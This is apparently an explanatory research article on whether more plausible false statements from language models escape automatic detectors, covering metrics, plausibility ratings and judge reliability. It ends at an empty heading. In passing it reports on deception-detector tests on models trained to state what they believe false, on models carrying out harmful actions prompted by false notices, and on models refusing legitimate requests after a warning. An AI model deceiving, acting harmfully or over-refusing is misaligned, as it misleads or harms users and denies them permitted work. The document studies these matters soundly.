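# Does higher plausibility make false statements generated by language models harder to detect automatically?

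## What it means for a falsehood to be plausible and to be detected

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting which words come next, and some of what they write is false. Many of these falsehoods are accidental and are called hallucinations. Others are deliberate, as when propagandists ask a model for fake news or researchers ask for false statements to use in tests. Human fact-checkers cannot keep up with either kind. According to *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), the world's roughly 400 fact-checking organisations complete about 110,000 checks a year. People therefore hope to catch many of these falsehoods with detectors, automatic systems that label a statement false or give it a score for falsity.

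Language models' false statements range from absurd to entirely believable, and one would expect detectors to miss the believable ones more often. This is harder to test than it looks, partly because plausibility is often built into the definition of hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) repeats a common definition, "plausible yet nonfactual content", which leaves no implausible hallucinations to compare with the plausible ones. A better definition for this question is any false or unsupported statement in a model's output, whether or not it is plausible.

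### Falsity, authorship and intent

Papers on synthetic misinformation use the word "detection" for three tasks: finding that a statement is false, finding that a machine wrote it, and finding that its author meant to deceive. The answers can easily differ for the same text. In *CrisisFake*, a study of social-media posts about disasters, Zhou and Zhan (2026) point out that a person can post a false rumour, that a model can restate an official warning accurately, and that a genuine victim may use a model to correct a message's grammar. A filter against machine-written posts would keep the rumour and might well remove the warning and the victim's message.

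People's accuracy in judging truth also differs from their accuracy in judging authorship. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants who read truthful AI-written items judged their truth correctly 65.8% of the time but their origin only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Still, what readers believe about authorship can affect how they judge truth. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, labeling AI-written headlines as AI-generated lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 0.11 points on six-point scales, and true headlines lost credibility too.

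Whether a false statement is deceptive depends on its author's intent. On the standard philosophical view, set out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), to deceive is to intentionally cause another agent to form a false belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, accordingly separate strategic deception from being wrong, hallucinating, and stating known falsehoods without aiming to deceive. Testing a lie detector requires evidence of what the model believes, whereas testing a falsity detector requires only knowing whether the statements are true. For example, *Did you lie?* (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 specially trained models whose written reasoning showed that they believed the opposite of what they said.

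The subject here is whether a statement is false. Who wrote it, and why, matters only where that changes the chance that a detector flags it as false.

Whether a claim can be labelled false depends on the available evidence and the date. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, took 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. Three annotators compared each claim with pages from vetted websites as of a stated date, because the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time. The pages supported 929 claims and refuted 250. Another 559 could be neither supported nor refuted, even though the annotators had more than nine candidate pages per claim on average. The remaining 175 were opinions or other statements that are neither true nor false. A researcher who counted every unsettled claim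 as false would more than triple the number of "falsehoods", and would then penalise detectors for failing to flag claims that nobody had shown to be untrue.

### Plausibility and its neighbours

Plausibility is how likely a statement seems to be true before anyone checks it, as rated by people or by a model. If a town library closes at five on Fridays and a chatbot says it closes at six, the answer is false but plausible, because many libraries close at six.

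True statements can be implausible, and false ones plausible. For example, most strangers would doubt a true report that a library stayed open until three in the morning during exam week. Some rating scales blur the difference. The one in *Believe It or Not* (2025) runs from impossible through "false but conceivably plausible" to true. An experiment by Kanaan, Lee and colleagues in *Beyond Belief* (2026) shows that using plausibility as a proxy for falsity, or the reverse, can cause large errors. They had four language models write misleading narratives about recent events and used GPT-4o-mini to keep those that looked credible and worth sharing. Two annotators then checked 150 of the remaining texts and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false, so it would have been correct for a detector to pass nearly all of them.

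Fluency is a property of the wording, so a fluent sentence can make an implausible claim. For example, "The library closes at six on Fridays and reopens at half past five the same evening" is good English but cannot be true. "Library close six Friday" is bad English, but its claim is as plausible as it would be in a grammatical sentence.

Persuasiveness is a property of the whole message and its effect on a reader. "It closes at six, I work there and I just changed the sign" makes the same claim about the closing time but adds support, which can make even an unlikely claim persuasive. An experimenter who adds such support changes more than the plausibility of the claim. A message can also get its recipient to act without being believed. Kanaan and colleagues gave five models false notices together with a user's request to act on them, and the models carried out the harmful action for 27%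 to 99% of the notices they had rated untrustworthy.

Plausibility is easily confused with closeness to the correct answer. Suppose a library closes at five. "The library closes at seven minutes past five" is closer to the truth than "the library closes at six", but it is less plausible because libraries close on the hour. In many test sets, small errors do tend to be more plausible, but a result about small errors doesn't necessarily apply to plausible ones.

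### Kinds of detector

A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled true or false, then scores each new statement. It learns whatever distinguishes the two groups, which could as easily be vocabulary or topic as factual accuracy. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) notes that such classifiers need large labelled datasets and generalize poorly to new domains and types of claim. In an early test of style as a signal, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, trained a style-based classifier to separate false from true machine-written answers about news articles, and it reached only 71% accuracy.

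A language-model judge is a general model instructed to say whether a statement is true or how believable it is. It needs no special training, and the survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) calls this kind of prompting a low-cost entry point. However, *Latent Fact-Checking* reports that a minor rewording of the instruction can cause large swings in accuracy on identical claims. In evidence-free detection, nobody looks anything up, so the judge has only the text and whatever the model retained from training. Such a judge has almost certainly never learned one town library's Friday hours, and it cannot have learned hours that changed after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end.

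A judge with retrieval gets documents along with the claim, for instance from a web search. It can read the library's own page if the search finds it. Experimenters sometimes remove that uncertainty by giving the judge gold evidence, the exact passage that settles the claim. This tests how well the judge reads but not how well it searches.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared several of these arrangements on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had graded on its six-point scale. They scored 15 models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights all six grades equally. Standard models without search or supplied text scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Extra reasoning before the answer changed scores little. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but the Gemini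 models did worse with search than without it and rarely cited any pages. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best model scored 0.90.

That last figure overstates how well the model can judge claims, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the model mostly had to match the claim to an existing fact-check. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The dependence on evidence seems more likely to last, at least for claims a model could not have learned in training.

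### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose three detectors each judge the same 100 false and 100 true claims. One flags claims selectively, one flags each claim with a 50% chance, and one flags every claim.

| Detector | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 | Macro F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 70 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
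| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Flags everything | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of false claims that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of true claims that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false. The selective detector flags 80 claims, of which 70 are false, so its precision is 70/80.

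F1 combines precision P and detection rate R as 2PR/(P + R). Macro F1 is the average of this score and the F1 calculated with true claims as the target. The selective detector leaves 120 claims unflagged, of which 90 are true, so its F1 on true claims is 0.82 and its macro F1 is 0.80.

AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a detector gives a random false claim a higher score for falsity than a random true one. It is most useful for detectors that give graded scores, because it does not depend on the threshold for flagging a claim. A yes-or-no detector produces ties, and each tie counts as half. For the selective detector, the chance of flagging the false claim and passing the true one is 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63. The chance that both claims get the same verdict is 0.34, and half of that is 0.17, so the AUC is 0.63 + 0.17 = 0.80. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, gives a shortcut for yes-or-no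 detectors, which is to add 1 to the detection rate, subtract the false-positive rate, and halve the result.

The choice of measure matters. In the table, flagging every claim takes no knowledge but gets a higher F1 than the coin flip. Powers attributes this to the F1 formula, which leaves out the true claims that a detector correctly doesn't flag.

Precision and F1 also depend on the proportion of claims that are false. If only 20 claims in 1,000 are false, the selective detector catches 14 of them and flags 98 true ones, so its precision drops from 0.88 to 0.13. Its detection rate, false-positive rate and AUC do not change.

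Refusals can distort the figures too. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, GPT-4o was 73% accurate and declined to classify 43% of claims. These figures total more than 100%, so the accuracy must exclude the declined claims. If they are counted as failures, the model got about 42% right.

### The question in exact form

Many experiments on deceptive text test detectors only on false items, so a detector that flags everything gets a perfect score. Real judges also lean toward flagging, some of them heavily. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had two model judges label sentences as factual, fictional or counterfactual. DeepSeek called 44.7% of the counterfactual sentences factual, while Kimi called 44.4% of the factual sentences counterfactual. A test made only of counterfactual sentences would have shown DeepSeek's errors but not Kimi's false alarms.

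Psychologists who study human readers addressed the same problem by measuring discernment, the gap between how believable people rate true statements and false ones on average. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled 67 papers with 194,438 participants and found a large gap of 1.12 standard deviations. They also found that people erred more by doubting true news than by believing false news. Both findings required studies that included true news as well as false.

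For model judges, Kanaan and colleagues give an example of how a one-sided test would mislead. They placed a message with no bearing on misinformation in front of the model Gemma-2-27B, and its credibility ratings for the machine-written narratives fell by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale. That looks like healthy caution until one sees the ratings for genuine public information, which fell by 0.30. The model had become more suspicious and less discerning. (The narratives were mostly not false, as the audit showed, so this is evidence about how ratings shift and not about catching falsehoods.)

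When the test includes true statements, the exact question is whether the probability of flagging a false statement, P(flagged | false, p, x), falls as its plausibility p rises and x stays the same. Here x stands for the statement's topic, its length and the evidence available to the detector.

Holding x fixed matters because plausibility is correlated with other things that can affect detection. An absurd rumour about a film star may have a dozen debunking articles online, while a believable error about a library's hours may have none. If a detector with web search catches only the rumour, the missing articles could explain the whole difference. A fairer comparison is between two false claims about the library, that it "closes at six" and that it "closes at three in the morning". They share a topic, are similar in length, and can be refuted by the same page of opening hours.

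The detection rate can fall in two ways as plausibility rises. Suppose a detector flags 90% of implausible false claims and 60% of plausible ones. If it also flags 50% of implausible true claims and 20% of plausible true ones, its AUC is 0.70 in both groups. It separates true from false equally well in each group but flags fewer plausible claims, whether true or false, so a lower threshold for plausible claims would recover the lost detections but raise more false alarms. If it instead flags 50% of true claims in both groups, its AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.55 as plausibility rises. Changing the threshold would then help very little, because the detector barely separates true from false among plausible claims.

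## How plausibility is rated, and what the ratings measure

To test whether more plausible false statements are harder to detect, researchers need a numerical measure of plausibility. They ask people or a language model to rate each statement, or they compute the probability a model assigns to it. These methods often give conflicting results, and each also measures things other than plausibility.

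### Ratings by people

The most direct way to measure plausibility is to have people rate a statement on a five- or seven-point scale and average their ratings. Zubiaga and Ji (2013), in *Tweet, but Verify*, did this with 332 pictures that circulated on Twitter during Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Professionals had established that 216 were real and 116 were fake. Nine paid raters read only the text of each tweet and rated from 1 to 5 how plausible it was that a real picture came with it. In separate tasks, raters saw either the picture alone or the whole tweet.

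The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.284 for the texts, 0.427 for the pictures and 0.391 for the whole tweets.

Averaging several raters' scores partly corrects for this. Suppose one rater's scores have reliability r, meaning that a share r of their variation reflects real differences between statements. The average of n raters' scores then has reliability nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). If we take alpha as a rough estimate of r, the nine raters' averages for the texts have a reliability of 0.78. With two raters it would be only 0.44, and reaching 0.90 would take 23.

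Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, collected about 23 ratings per sentence for simple events such as "The nanny tutored the boy". The average ratings were very consistent, correlating at 0.90 between sentences with nearly the same meaning. But the researchers had excluded participants who didn't rate ordinary events at least one point above impossible ones, which somewhat inflates the correlation.

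Reliable ratings can still be a poor guide to truth. Zubiaga and Ji took an average rating above 3.5 to mean that raters judged the picture real. Their precision and recall figures imply that, by this rule, raters judged about 64 of the 116 fakes real from the text alone and about 39 from the whole tweet. These mistaken ratings are useful for testing detectors, because a test needs falsehoods that people find believable.

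Raters also answer different questions in different studies. Kauf and colleagues asked how likely an event was to occur in the real world, while Kanaan and colleagues asked how trustworthy a claim would feel to an average reader. A dull, official-sounding notice about an unusual event could score low on the first question and high on the second. Likelihood scales also distinguish poorly between events rated near zero. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), people could tell impossible events, such as drying a towel with water, from inconceivable ones, such as drying it with Tuesday, but gave both a likelihood near zero.

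Some definitions of plausibility are further from a reader's first impression. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong answer plausible if it is of the right type, as "France" is for a question about a country, and they used a model with web search to classify the answers. One model they tested named the violinist Yehudi Menuhin's father as "Salomon Menuhin", which counts as implausible because no publicly known person has that name, although most readers would believe it until they looked it up. Some medical benchmarks use tiers of difficulty instead of plausibility, and other studies define plausibility as confidence.

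### Ratings by language models

A language model can rate thousands of statements cheaply. The researcher gives the model a statement and a question about it, and the model returns a number or a yes or no. If given two statements, the model can instead choose between them.

Early results depended heavily on how the question was asked. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, gave small models pairs of sentences such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The instruction-trained version of Mistral was right for 84% of pairs when asked which sentence was more plausible. When it rated each sentence separately from 1 to 7, it gave the more plausible one a higher rating in only 61% of pairs. Its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, on a yes-or-no question that defined "plausible". Two other models,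 Falcon and MPT, were at chance with every wording.

Those models had only 7 billion parameters, and larger ones do better. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) concludes that direct questions work only with sufficiently large models. It also concludes that, with such models, direct questions can be more robust than sentence probabilities when a sentence is unlike the model's usual style.

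Greater capability creates another difficulty, though, because a more capable model is more likely to have learned the correct answer. A plausibility rating should reflect how believable a statement seems before any checking. If a model has learned that a library closes at five, it may rate "six" as implausible simply because six is wrong. The rating then partly measures whether the model has learned the truth, and the falsehoods rated as plausible are mostly the ones the model doesn't recognise as false.

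Kanaan and colleagues reduced this problem by using events from after the models' knowledge cutoffs and by instructing their judge, GPT-4o-mini, to estimate how credible a text would feel to an average online reader. To check the judge's scores, they had two people rate 180 of the texts for trustworthiness without seeing those scores. The correlation between the two people's average rating and the judge's score was only 0.22.

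Noise in the human ratings partly explains the low correlation with the judge's scores. The two raters gave the same score to 46% of the texts, and their mean scores were 3.53 and 2.75. Their agreement implies a reliability of about 0.56 for the average of their ratings, and the standard correction for this raises the correlation to about 0.30. The texts were also fairly similar, which tends to lower any correlation. Even so, the judge seems to have been a weak substitute for human readers.

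The human raters agreed more often when they compared texts. When two annotators chose the more trustworthy of two texts on the same topic, they agreed on 174 of 200 pairs. Comparisons avoid the problem that some raters score more generously than others, but they show only which text ranks higher, not by how much.

### The probability of a sentence

The third method asks the model nothing. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and the log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the logarithms:

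log P(sentence) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The result is a single number that doesn't depend on the wording of a question. But the researcher needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies increasingly restrict.

Length is a problem because every added token lowers the sum, however believable the sentence is. If each token has a probability of 0.2, a ten-token sentence scores −16.1 and a fifteen-token sentence −24.1. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025), a study of how models evaluate "if … then" statements, therefore also computes perplexity, which is based on the average log probability per token. Both sentences have a perplexity of 5. Rare words still affect the average. "The library shuts at eighteen hundred hours" makes the same claim as "The library closes at six", but most models would assign it a lower probability.

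Kauf and colleagues (2022) used five language models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), to score pairs of event descriptions. When one event was impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher", the models scored the possible event higher in 93% to 98% of pairs. When one event was possible but unlikely, such as the boy tutoring the nanny, they scored the likelier event higher in only 74% to 84% of pairs. Average human ratings were higher for the likelier event in 95% of these pairs.

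Those figures compare two sentences made of the same words. Log-probability did much worse across different sentences. Its average correlation with human ratings was 0.59 in the set with impossible events and 0.17 in the set with unlikely ones. Because the plausible and implausible versions of a sentence shared their words, the models gave them similar scores, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.95. People's ratings of the two versions showed no such similarity. Replacing words with near-synonyms also changed the models' scores considerably, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.56 between the original and reworded sentences. Kauf and colleagues concluded that raw probability cannot be used directly as an indicator of plausibility.

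They suggest that part of the problem comes from what people choose to write about. People rarely report that a library closed at its usual time, but they do report that it closed because of escaped snakes. Unlikely events are therefore overrepresented in the text that models learn from, and ordinary ones are underrepresented. Impossible events hardly appear at all, which would explain why models separate them from the others so well.

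A model's internal activations may hold better information about plausibility than its probabilities do. Kauf and colleagues trained simple classifiers that could tell plausible from implausible events using these activations, and *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) also finds that internal representations reflect human judgements of event plausibility. Probabilities can miss plausibility differences that people recognise. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) tested people and models on ambiguous Turkish sentences in which knowledge of the world favours one reading. People succeeded at the task, but the models, which were scored by average log-probability, did not.

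*Believe It or Not* reports the best result for log-probability. The study trained Llama 3.3 70B to accept 24 false facts, one at a time, and measured how consistently it then answered as though each were true. The untrained model's rating of a fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted this consistency only weakly. The log-probability it assigned to the fact was a better predictor, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures, accounting for roughly 60% of the variation between facts.

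The researchers computed this log-probability for the false option in multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option, not for a whole sentence. Because the options competed directly, length and rare words affected it much less. It also reflects how far the model already favoured the falsehood, so it's not surprising that it predicted how readily the model would adopt it. The researchers measured what a retrained model accepts, which is different from what a detector misses.

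One experiment in the same paper did involve detection. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, then trained classifiers on its internal activations to pick out the false ones. The classifiers caught most of the false facts but missed all those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier news, the two most plausible categories. This is consistent with plausible falsehoods being harder to detect. However, each category had few facts, and the plausible ones were about news while many of the others were about science or history, so topic could explain some of the difference.

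### How arguments change the ratings

All these methods treat plausibility as a property of the statement, but ratings also depend on what accompanies it. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, using 100 everyday questions from two benchmarks, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA. They took the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question, and had GPT-4o write short arguments for and against every answer. People and 17 language models then rated the answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) alongside one or both arguments. The study collected 3,000 new human ratings and 13,600 from models, and took the human ratings without arguments from earlier work.

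The table gives the change in the average rating when raters saw one argument. It separates OpenAI's models from the others because an OpenAI model wrote the arguments.

| Benchmark | Raters | Correct answer, argument for | Wrong answer, argument for | Correct answer, argument against | Wrong answer, argument against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA | People | −0.26 | +0.47 | −1.39 | −0.49 |
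| Social IQA | OpenAI models | +0.26 | +0.88 | −1.70 | −0.74 |
| Social IQA | Other models | +0.42 | +0.82 | −1.09 | −0.45 |
| CommonsenseQA | People | −0.44 | +0.45 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
| CommonsenseQA | OpenAI models | +0.25 | +1.03 | −1.74 | −0.76 |
| CommonsenseQA | Other models | +0.31 | +0.92 | −1.21 | −0.47 |

Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by about half a point among people and by nearly a full point among models. They also narrowed the gap between correct and wrong answers. On Social IQA, people rated correct answers 1.76 points above wrong ones without arguments, and 1.03 points above when each answer had a supporting argument. For OpenAI's models, the gap shrank from 1.73 to 1.11. The length of the argument made almost no difference.

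People rated correct answers lower after reading an argument in favour of them. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes readers wonder why it needs an argument. The models' ratings did not fall in this way. When raters saw arguments both for and against, ratings of correct answers fell in every group.

The paper also reports an "anchoring effect", in which answers with high initial ratings gained less from an argument. Anchoring may not explain this, because an answer that starts near 5 has little room to rise, and an average that was high partly by luck will tend to fall when other people rate it.

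The study used common-sense questions, where the "correct" answer is the one people find most plausible, so it measures changes in belief rather than failures to detect false facts. It still implies that experimenters should rate the claim alone and the claim with its supporting text separately, because otherwise they cannot tell which of the two a detector responded to.

### What a plausibility filter lets through

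Researchers often use plausibility ratings to choose their test items. *Beyond Belief*, by Kanaan and colleagues, shows how this can go wrong. Four models wrote 10,794 narratives about recent events in elections, public services, health, finance and education, all intended to mislead. GPT-4o-mini scored each one for credibility from 0 to 1 and predicted whether people would share it. The researchers kept the 8,201 texts (76%) that scored at least 0.60 and seemed likely to spread.

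The audit of 150 accepted texts found almost no misinformation. None of the texts was verifiably false, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 2.5% for the share of false texts. Eight were misleading, all because of an invented statistic that a control condition had put into the prompt. On the 60 texts that both annotators read, they agreed completely about which were problematic, though they often disagreed about whether a text was true or merely unverifiable.

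This was partly due to the models that wrote the text. In a separate exercise, two models asked for misinformation used vague phrases, such as "many residents" and "some experts", that give a fact-checker little to refute. These phrases appeared roughly once or twice per paragraph, and not at all when the requests were neutral.

The form of a text affected whether the filter accepted it. With topic and event held fixed, the filter accepted 90% of texts written as news reports and 45% of those that told the reader to do something. Kanaan and colleagues later generated false notices that asked readers to act. The filter accepted 1 of the 800 about consumer finance and disaster relief, many of which resembled familiar scams, so the researchers had to keep some rejected notices to cover those topics.

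Filtering for plausibility can therefore remove a larger share of false texts than of true ones, because true statements tend to be more plausible. Suppose 300 of 1,000 texts are false, and a filter keeps 90% of the true texts and 30% of the false ones. It keeps 630 true texts and 90 false ones, so the false share drops from 30% to 12.5%. If a researcher then labelled all 720 texts false, a perfect detector would flag only the 90 that are false, and its reported detection rate would be 12.5%. Kanaan and colleagues did not audit the rejected texts, so nobody can tell how much of their result came from the filter rather than the writers.

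On a seven-point scale, three models rated genuine information only 0.38 to 0.62 points above the generated narratives. The gaps were 2.09 to 2.43 points for older material, which consisted of 466 credible news items and 490 claims that fact-checkers had found false. This difference is not strong evidence that plausible machine-written falsehoods escape detection, because the audit found that most of the generated narratives were true, and true narratives should be rated close to genuine information. Some of the older claims may also have been in the models' training data, which could have made them easier to identify as false.

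Credibility ratings also predicted models' actions poorly. In the experiment with false notices, models took harmful actions more often when they weren't asked for a rating, by 15 percentage points on average, so asking for one had made them more careful. Adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the ratings by 0.96 points but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. A plain warning reduced harmful actions in four of five models, by 8 to 21 percentage points, but it also made some models refuse legitimate requests. The share of these that Gemini-3.6-Flash completed fell from 89% to 48%.

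### When one model supplies both the rating and the verdict

An experiment on plausibility and detection needs to measure how plausible each false statement is and whether a detector catches it. Getting both measurements from the same language model is convenient, but it can guarantee the finding that plausible falsehoods are harder to detect. For example, people might find 100 false claims equally believable, while a model accepts only 40 of them. The model rates those 40 as plausible and, as the detector, passes them as true. It rates the other 60 as implausible and flags them. The detection rate is then zero for "plausible" falsehoods and 100% for "implausible" ones, even though the claims did not differ in plausibility to human readers.

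GPT-4o-mini had selected the narratives, so Kanaan and colleagues avoided part of this problem by reporting its credibility ratings only for comparison. Other datasets rely more heavily on models. For *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), researchers used Claude models to help write 540 fabricated claims at four levels of plausibility, filtered the claims using model judgements, and then checked a sample by hand.

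Using a second model as the rater is of limited help, because models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges mark wrong answers as correct when they share the error, and that they overrate weaker models most when these come from the same company or family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. Using a different type of system may not solve the problem either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models that graded the same work.

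Using a large panel of models does not make up for this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. A panel of n judges with an average error correlation of ρ carries about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, which is 3.5 for this panel. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would carry less information than five independent judges.

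Independent plausibility ratings would come from people who have not looked the claim up, do not know whether it is true and have not seen the detector's verdict. Each statement, true or false, would have enough raters for a stable average, and someone else would use evidence to establish which statements are false. The ratings might still correlate with a model's errors, since people and models both learn, for example, that libraries tend to close on the hour. That correlation would be a finding about plausibility, whereas a correlation with the model's own ratings could arise automatically.

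Human ratings are expensive, so large studies will probably keep using models to rate most statements. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. To apply this to plausibility, researchers would have people rate a random sample of the statements, then check whether the relation between plausibility and detection is the same with the human ratings as with the model's.

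## Detectors that use plausibility as their test of truth

A detector is especially likely to miss a plausible falsehood when it has no evidence about the claim. If it never learned the fact in question, it can do little more than estimate how often claims of that kind are true, which is a plausibility rating. If asked whether the town library closes at six on Fridays, for example, it effectively answers for libraries in general. It treats a high rating as a sign of truth, so it misses false claims that it rates as plausible.

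### Scores and thresholds

A simple model gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Suppose a detector gives each claim a plausibility score and flags every claim that scores below a threshold t. The scores of true claims follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μT and standard deviation σT, and the scores of false claims follow another with mean μF and standard deviation σF. Then:

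Detection rate = Φ((t − μF) / σF)

False-positive rate = Φ((t − μT) / σT)

AUC = Φ((μT − μF) / √(σT² + σF²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The AUC formula holds because AUC is the chance that a random true claim scores higher than a random false one, and the true claim's score minus the false claim's, when both are independent and normal, is also normal, with mean μT − μF and variance σT² + σF².

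In an invented example, true claims average 7 on a ten-point plausibility scale and false claims average 5, both with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the detector flags everything below 5.5. More plausible false claims, which average 6.5, then replace the original false ones.

| Average score of false claims | Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 5.5 | 63% | 16% | 0.83 |
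| 6.5 | 5.5 | 25% | 16% | 0.59 |
| 6.5 | 7.0 | 63% | 50% | 0.59 |

The more plausible falsehoods cut the detection rate from 63% to 25%. Raising the threshold to 7.0 brings the rate back to 63%, but the detector then flags half of all true claims. The detector does worse because the two averages are closer together.

In this model, plausible falsehoods escape by definition, because the detector's own score is the measure of plausibility. Whether falsehoods that *people* find plausible escape depends on how closely the detector's scores follow people's ratings. Let r be the correlation between the two among false claims, and let z be the number of standard deviations by which people rate a claim above the average false claim. If both sets of ratings are normal, then:

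P(flagged | false, z) = Φ((t − μF − rσF z) / (σF √(1 − r²)))

For the first row of the table, if r is 0.8, the detector flags 97% of false claims that people rate one standard deviation below average for plausibility and 22% of those they rate one standard deviation above it. If r is 0.22, the rates are 71% and 55%. The effect on falsehoods that people find believable could therefore be very large or fairly modest, depending on r.

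### Perplexity as a fact-checker

Before ChatGPT, researchers tried a crude version of this with sentence probabilities. In *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021) observed that GPT-2, a small early language model, tended to give false claims a higher perplexity than true ones, meaning that it assigned their words lower probabilities. "All dogs speak English fluently" had a perplexity of 328, against 44 for "Chicago is one of the cities in the United States". "Washing hands helps the spread of diseases" had a perplexity of 201, against 97 for the true version, which replaces "helps" with "prevents".

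Making the hand-washing sentence false roughly doubled its perplexity, but even the true version had about four times the perplexity of a true sentence calling Beyoncé one of the world's most famous singers. These are only a few illustrative examples, but they show why a threshold strict enough to catch believable falsehoods about famous people would flag many true statements about less familiar subjects.

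Lee and colleagues also gave GPT-2 relevant evidence for each claim, because the model predates COVID-19, the subject of two of their three test sets. They put the evidence before the claim and measured the claim's perplexity given that evidence. They then used a few labelled claims to choose the threshold.

With 50 labelled claims, the method reached a macro F1 of 0.74 on scientific claims about COVID-19, 0.60 on political and social claims about it, and 0.65 on claims people wrote by altering Wikipedia sentences. The best classifiers trained on the same 50 claims scored 0.54, 0.45 and 0.48. That was a real improvement for a method with one adjustable number. But 0.60 is a poor score on the political and social claims, because the method was given the PolitiFact fact-checkers' explanations as evidence.

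### Plausibility scores as verdicts

More recently, in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024) had five language models rate the plausibility of news items from 1 to 10, and used the ratings to judge whether the items were true. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, all now well behind current systems.

Asking GPT-4o about plausibility instead of truth made little difference to its performance. On PolitiFact claims from 2015 to 2018, its AUC was 0.775 when the question was about "factuality" and 0.753 when it was about "plausibility". On claims from 2021 to 2024, the figures were 0.815 and 0.822. This is what one would expect if judgements of truth made without evidence were mostly judgements of plausibility, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4o was answering the same question both times.

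Chen and colleagues also tracked how detection changed with the date of the claim, running the models without retrieval on 9,244 claims from PolitiFact and 3,212 from Snopes, another fact-checking site. On Snopes, GPT-4o was nearly perfect on older claims, probably because it had seen many of them in training. It did worse on claims from around and after its knowledge cutoff, but adding Google results made up most of the difference.

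On PolitiFact, detection improved over the years and kept improving after the cutoff, when the models could no longer have learned the answers. GPT-4o's plausibility scores stayed roughly the same for true claims but fell for false ones, and this widening gap may explain the improvement. When Chen and colleagues read some of the claims, they found that older falsehoods tended to be exaggerations that took research to refute, whereas recent ones were more sensational. The recent claims also included more that PolitiFact graded "false" and fewer that it graded "barely true".

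GPT-4o produced both the plausibility scores and the verdicts here, so the link between them is partly automatic. A second test partly avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a much smaller model with far less world knowledge, to classify PolitiFact claims directly. Its AUC was 0.680 when trained on claims from 2015 and tested on claims from 2016, and 0.765 when trained on claims from 2022 and tested on claims from 2023 and 2024. The classifier never rated plausibility, yet it also did better in the years when GPT-4o rated falsehoods as less plausible. However, other things about the claims may also have changed between those years.

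The trend persisted when the researchers removed the speaker's name or the date, or paraphrased the claim. Similarly, in Kanaan and colleagues' archive of false claims and credible news, the gap in credibility ratings hardly changed when they removed quotations, attributions and the names of American politicians from the false claims. In both studies, the models seem to have responded mainly to the claims' content.

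### News that the models could not have learned

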